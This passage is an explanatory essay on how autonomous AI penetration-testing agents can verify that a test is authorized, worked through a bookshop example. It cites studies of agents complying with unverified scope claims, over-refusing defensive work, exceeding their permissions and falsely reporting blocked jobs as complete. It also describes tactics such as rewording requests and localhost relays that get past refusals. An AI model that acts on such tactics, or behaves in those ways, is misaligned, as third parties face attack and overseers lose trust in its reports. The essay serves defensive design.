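OWASP still lists the standard as an early-stage project at version 0.1.0. No body certifies tools against it, and a vendor may assess its own product. On November 4, the Cloud Security Alliance released another standard, the *Autonomous Pentest Assurance Standard (APAS)* (2026), but it concerns whether a client can rely on a tool's results. The alliance forbids anyone to present an APAS certificate as proof that a tool is safe to deploy, and nobody can issue a certificate until the alliance publishes further documents.

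A client therefore can't yet ask for an independent certificate that a tool enforces its scope, but it can run its own test. Astra says OWASP provides a procedure for this. Alder could set up a spare server, leave it out of the grant, and point the tool at it. This test would have exposed NeuroSploit's flaw in a few minutes.

### When the scope itself is wrong

A monitor enforces whatever scope it receives. David and colleagues list the contract among the things a user of their system has to trust, and say that the monitor doesn't correct mistakes in it. If Alder signs a grant that includes the warehouse server it sold, the harness will allow the attack every time, because the signature is valid, the dates are right, and the target is on the list.

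Better signatures don't change this. *EP Authorization Receipts* (2026), a draft specification for signed approvals, was submitted to the IETF, the internet's main standards body. It states that verifying an approval offline does not establish that the action is legal or that the approver understood it. Even the link between the approver's identifier and a real person depends on trusting whoever runs the directory.

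The model may detect scope errors that the monitor can't. If the warehouse server's login page shows another company's name, the monitor's address check will still pass, but a model that reads the page has a reason to doubt the scope. The agent can then leave the server alone, since the monitor doesn't require it to test every permitted target. This helps only if the harness gives the agent a working way to pause and report the discrepancy, and the operator has someone at Alder who can find out who owns the server.

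## What should an agent require when told a test is authorized?

Models often go along with a request for a penetration test because it sounds like one. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, Jones, Dziemian and colleagues (2026) asked eight models to examine real public websites in sectors such as healthcare and government and plan a search for weaknesses. The prompts contained a scope and rules of engagement, which anyone could have typed. Six of the models never refused, and GPT-5.2, the most cautious, refused 13% of the time. When asked afterward to explain their reasons, the models mostly cited the scope and rules in the prompt. In 69% of the explanations, they also cited a defensive purpose that the prompt never mentioned.

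Those prompts asked only for reconnaissance and a plan, so the low refusal rates are easier to defend than they look. But Jones and colleagues also ran 800 tests that involved breaking in, through vulnerable pages they had blended into the real sites. An agent looked at the target and then refused in only 18 of those tests.

A better procedure would use the requester's answers to describe the test, and get evidence of the owner's agreement from other sources. Most published guidance is for the companies that build and run agents. In *AI Pentesting*, a list of minimum safety requirements from the testing company Aikido, Shah says the product should enforce authorization technically instead of trusting what users declare.

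### What a liar would have to fake

The table sorts the safeguards by who can supply them.

| Supplied by | Safeguard | What a liar could fake | Cost to the liar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requester, when asked | Named targets | Any name or address | None |
| Requester, when asked | Exclusions | A plausible list | A minute's thought |
| Requester, when asked | Dates | Any dates | None |
| Requester, when asked | A named authorizer | A real executive's name | A quick search |
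| Requester, when asked | A contact | A number that an accomplice answers | The price of a phone line |
| Agent | Reading published policies | A genuine policy that covers somebody else | A quick search |
| Agent | Looking up a token | A token on someone else's domain | Breaking in first, or tricking an administrator |
| Agent | Keeping a log | Log entries, if the liar runs the harness | Little, unless the client already holds the hashes |
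| Agent | Stopping at the edge of scope | The scope itself | None, unless the agent also checks for a token |
| Operator or platform | Identity checks | A stolen account or a front company | Money, effort and a risk of arrest |
| Operator or platform | Network limits | Nothing, for a customer; an operator can remove them | High for a customer, none for an operator |
| Operator or platform | A working way to abort | A command that does nothing, if the liar is the operator | None for an operator |
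| Operator or platform | Someone who answers the phone | An accomplice | Low if the requester supplies the number, high if the agent finds it independently |

The agent should question the requester even though a liar can invent all the answers in a few minutes. An honest tester may realize while answering that nobody has checked who hosts the shop. The answers also limit what a liar can do. A liar who names Alder's shop tells the agent which domain to check for a token, and one who names their own server can only get the agent to attack that server.

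An agent can't stop a lying operator by asking questions, because the operator controls the harness. These safeguards mainly protect third parties when the operator is honest but a customer is dishonest or mistaken.

Network limits are useful even when nobody lies. *Legal Boundaries of AI Penetration Testing*, guidance from XBOW, another testing company, cites an April 2026 Cloud Security Alliance study in which 53% of organizations reported that AI agents exceeded their intended permissions at least occasionally. The figure covers AI agents in general, so the rate for testing tools could be higher or lower.

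### One request, from the first question to a redirect

The firm that Alder Books hired gives the job to an AI security agent. At three on a Monday afternoon, an employee of the firm types, "Test shop.alder.example, it's authorized."

#### The first questions

The agent puts its questions in one message, so the employee has to stop work only once:

1. Which names and addresses may the test cover, and which systems are off limits?
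2. On which dates may it run, and at what hours?
3. Which methods does the permission cover, and does it cover an AI agent working on its own?
4. Who at Alder approved the test, and who will answer the phone while it runs?
5. Who hosts the shop?

The employee uploads Alder's agreement, which covers most of these but doesn't mention AI agents. Securify's *COAST*, a proposed scale for how independently security tools act, finds that the industry has not agreed on what a clause such as "automated tools are permitted" authorizes. Alder's chief information officer may have been thinking of a scanner when she signed, so the employee has to ask her whether the agreement covers an AI agent.

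#### Harmless preparation

In the meantime, the agent can open the shop as any visitor would, look up who holds the server's address, and read the hosting company's testing rules. Jones and colleagues recommend that an agent check a site's technical headers, security certificate and content before deciding whether to proceed. Here the agent finds books on sale and a working checkout, so it treats the shop as a live business.

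The agent can also draft a plan that lists the parts of the shop to test, but it should leave out working exploits. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) counts writing an exploit as a meaningful contribution to an attack even if someone else has to run it. Port scans should also wait until the agreed hours.

The agent gives the employee a token for Alder's administrator to publish. By 9:30 that evening, it has this record:

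| Item | Answer | How anyone checked it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | The shop and Alder's 16 addresses | The agent found the token in Alder's domain records, and the host confirmed the addresses |
| Approval | Alder's chief information officer signed the agreement | The employee reached her through Alder's switchboard |
| Use of an AI agent | She signed an amendment that afternoon | She confirmed it in the same call |
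| Hours | 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. London time | The agreement states them, and the harness enforces them |
| Exclusions | The payment processor, and anything not listed | The agreement states them, and the harness blocks every unlisted address |
| Contacts | Two people at Alder | The employee called both, and both answered |

If the token hadn't appeared, the agent would have kept preparing and told the employee what was missing.

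#### The first intrusive act

At 10 p.m. the harness makes the attack tools available. The agent scans the shop's server, finds an administrator login page and tries some default passwords. The agreement allows password guessing and the harness checks every request, so nobody needs to approve each guess.

When one password works and the account can open customers' orders, the agent stops and asks a person. XBOW recommends a mandatory review before an agent gains higher privileges, moves to another machine, reaches sensitive data or interacts with live systems. Nearly everything in Alder's test involves live systems, so the agreement has to specify in advance which routine actions on the live shop need no further approval.

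AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends avoiding "rubber-stamp approvals" by pausing only for high-risk actions, giving the reviewer enough context and a deadline, and naming a backup reviewer. The agent's message should therefore explain what the account can reach and what the agent proposes to do. It should also offer stopping as a normal choice, since a tired reviewer will probably accept the default.

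If nobody replies, the agent leaves the orders alone and works on something else. In its lowest tier, OWASP requires testing tools to have a safe default for decisions that time out and to get a human decision before doing anything irreversible.

#### A redirect out of scope

Later that night, the agent tests the checkout, and the shop redirects it to the payment processor's page. The harness blocks the request because the address isn't on the list. The agent logs the blocked request and goes back to testing Alder's side of the checkout.

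The employee sees the log entry and types, "The processor is fine with it, go ahead." The agent should treat this message, like the original sentence, as a claim to check, and the harness should keep blocking the page until the processor itself agrees. OWASP's lowest tier also requires tools to reject claims of authority and resist attempts to persuade them to widen the scope.

Shah reports that agents told to test a staging site, a copy used for trying out changes, sometimes try to follow links to the live site. This happens often enough to plan for.

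### Demanding more as the possible harm grows

An agent that demanded every safeguard before opening a home page would be useless, and one that needed only a token to delete a database would be dangerous. The demands could rise roughly like this:

| Act | Example | What the agent should have first |
|---|---|---|
| What any visitor can do | Opening the home page | The request alone |
| Probing | Scanning ports | Named targets, dates, and either a token or published permission such as a bug bounty |
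| Trying to get in | Guessing passwords, running an exploit | All of the above, written permission for the method, and limits that the harness enforces |
| Going further after a break-in | Reading customer orders, attacking a second machine | All of the above, and approval of that step by someone with the authority to give it |
| Risking lasting harm | Deleting records, flooding a server | Direct confirmation from the system owner and the host, and a person in control throughout |

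Alder's agreement forbids the acts in the last row, so no approval given during the night should permit them. Sprocket Security's *Safety Framework for Autonomous Offensive Security Agents* has operators disable by default both denial-of-service attacks and techniques that destroy data.

Linder and colleagues provide a way to decide which row an unfamiliar act belongs in. They had experts rate requests on five properties:

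- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm the attack could do
- how much skill the work takes
- how much it would help a defender
- how often honest users ask for it

The harm rating takes into account how far the damage could spread, whether anyone could reverse it, and how likely the victim is to notice. In one series of examples, scanning a private program for common flaws contributes little to an attack, and writing exploits for those flaws contributes much more. If the model must also find vulnerable machines online and run the exploits against them, it carries out nearly all of the attack.

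The experts ignored the stated purpose of each request because attackers can lie about it. Linder and colleagues show why this is sensible, using the example of a request to copy password files from cloud storage and then delete the logs. Three leading models refused the request when it had one introduction and complied when it had another, although the requested actions were identical.

The technical content of a request can't show who owns the target. An agent should use that content to decide how much evidence to demand, then use the evidence to judge whether the owner agreed to the test.

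An attacker can also split a dangerous job into harmless-looking pieces, a weakness that Linder and colleagues acknowledge. A harness can partly compensate if it classifies each action in light of what the agent has already gained during the run. For example, opening a page of orders is ordinary for a customer, but it belongs in the fourth row once the agent has logged in with an administrator's password.

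Jones and colleagues would have agents always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transportation systems. That rule is reasonable for a general assistant that can't check whether a test is authorized, but applied to every agent it would deny help to the organizations that may need testing most. Human testers already test public bodies' systems, and Anthropic's highest access tier covers power grids. Jones and colleagues describe their list as a starting point, and a better version would probably require the strongest evidence of authorization for these systems instead of banning the work.

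### The same request on a practice machine or a testing platform

If shop.alder.example is a practice machine on a student's laptop, nobody else has to consent. The agent needs a list of targets and a working way to give up, and can skip the token and the phone calls. But it first has to know that the machine is for practice, and the address alone is poor evidence of that.

When Jones and colleagues put a dummy server behind a real organization's web address, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and both GPT models refused every time, although no real system was at risk. When they instead relayed real websites through "localhost", the name a computer uses for itself, the eight models recognized the site as real at most 15% of the time. A criminal could easily set up the same relay, so an agent that relaxes its requirements for localhost gives criminals a way to avoid all of them.

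The operator can provide better evidence by sealing the network. AWS's *AGENTSEC09-BP04 Establish scoped and controlled testing environments for agent security assessments* covers tests that attack AI agents, but much of its advice also applies to tests that agents carry out. It recommends mock versions of outside services, credentials that work only in the test environment, and a list of exclusions that the team writes before starting. An agent in such an environment should still stop if it reaches something out of scope, since isolation can fail, as it did at Anthropic.

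On a testing company's own platform, most of the questions should already be answered before anyone types a request. Sprocket Security's framework calls for verifying authorization and loading a machine-readable scope during setup. It also has the operator check that the barrier blocks targets known to be out of scope. The agent then only has to match a request such as "Test shop.alder.example" to a current job on file. If it finds two, it asks the employee which one they mean, and if it finds none, it goes back to the full list of questions.

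XBOW wants the rules to state which repairs the agent may retest automatically and when a newly discovered attack route needs fresh authorization. If Alder fixes the default password, the agent could try that password again under the old permission, but it would need a new decision before testing a new server behind the login page.

Clients can now also check whether a testing firm is accredited in the use of AI. CREST added an optional module for AI-enabled penetration testing to its standard in July 2026, and Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* lists the first ten firms to pass. Like other vetting, this accreditation isn't evidence that Alder agreed to tonight's test.

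### Objections and replies

#### Honest testers do the paperwork while liars make it up

Caution already hinders defenders. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 2,390 requests that students sent to three models while defending live systems in a US competition. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, with vague answers counted as refusals. They refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (making a computer harder to attack) and 34.3% of those about malware analysis.

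The models refused 21.8% of requests that mentioned authorization or the competition, compared with 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers reworded the first group to remove those mentions, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%, so the mentions probably caused much of the difference.

All three models date from 2024. The newer models that Jones and colleagues tested tended to treat a stated scope as a reason to comply. Both reactions are responses to wording and don't depend on whether the owner agreed to the test.

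Most of the students' requests wouldn't trigger any questions under the scheme above, because hardening one's own server or studying malware doesn't involve attacking anyone. For a real penetration test, a competent firm already has the answers on file. The token is a heavier burden, since a tester could lose a day waiting for the client's administrator, but a liar can't make one up. The delay seems acceptable if it prevents an attack on a stranger, especially if the agent can use the day to prepare.

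#### Refusals drive people to tools with no checks

Campbell and colleagues point out that attackers can choose unrestricted models or train the refusals out, while defenders usually have to use whatever their employer approves. Asking questions about authorization won't stop criminals like those who ran Cairn with models that never refused.

But mainstream tools still seem useful to unskilled attackers. The amateur who breached 14 companies kept using Claude and Codex after they blocked him, and rewording his requests wouldn't have got him past a token check.

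How the agent refuses probably affects whether honest testers leave. "I can't help with that" gives them no reason to stay, but an agent that explains which item is missing, supplies the token and continues with the plan is still useful. Campbell and colleagues studied single exchanges, so their data can't show how many people went elsewhere after a refusal. They also warn that a defensive agent blocked halfway through a job may report it as complete. Any agent that declines some of the work should therefore list what it didn't do.

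#### An agent has nothing to lose

Someone who signs a false declaration for Alder may lose a job or a lawsuit, but the agent that accepts it loses nothing, which is a good reason not to leave acceptance to the agent alone. The Cloud Security Alliance says the service contract and insurance policies must explicitly cover liability for the AI's autonomous actions. XBOW wants the contract to cover the cost of out-of-scope activity and harm to third parties. It adds that a promise to stay within authorization offers limited protection if the product can't prevent or detect violations.

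*FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, calls securing agents "a shared responsibility". Shared responsibility can leave each party expecting another to check. IANS recommends documenting the customer's and vendor's duties before deployment, and warns that others may attribute harmful activity to the customer's cloud environment. The agent can help by also asking who at the testing firm is responsible for this run. If the firm can't name anyone, the agent shouldn't start intrusive work.

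#### A completed form looks like permission

A detailed scope can make a false request more convincing. When Jones and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.5 to explain its choices, it apologized for having helped and asked to see documents proving authorization. They found this worrying because a liar can easily forge documents. An agent that collects a target list, a signatory and a set of dates may still have no evidence that the test is authorized.

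This is why Alder's record has its last column. The agent should fill it in for every item, write "not checked" where that is true, and show it to anyone who must approve a step. An approver who sees "named by the requester, not confirmed" beside the chief information officer's name will know that someone still has to call her.
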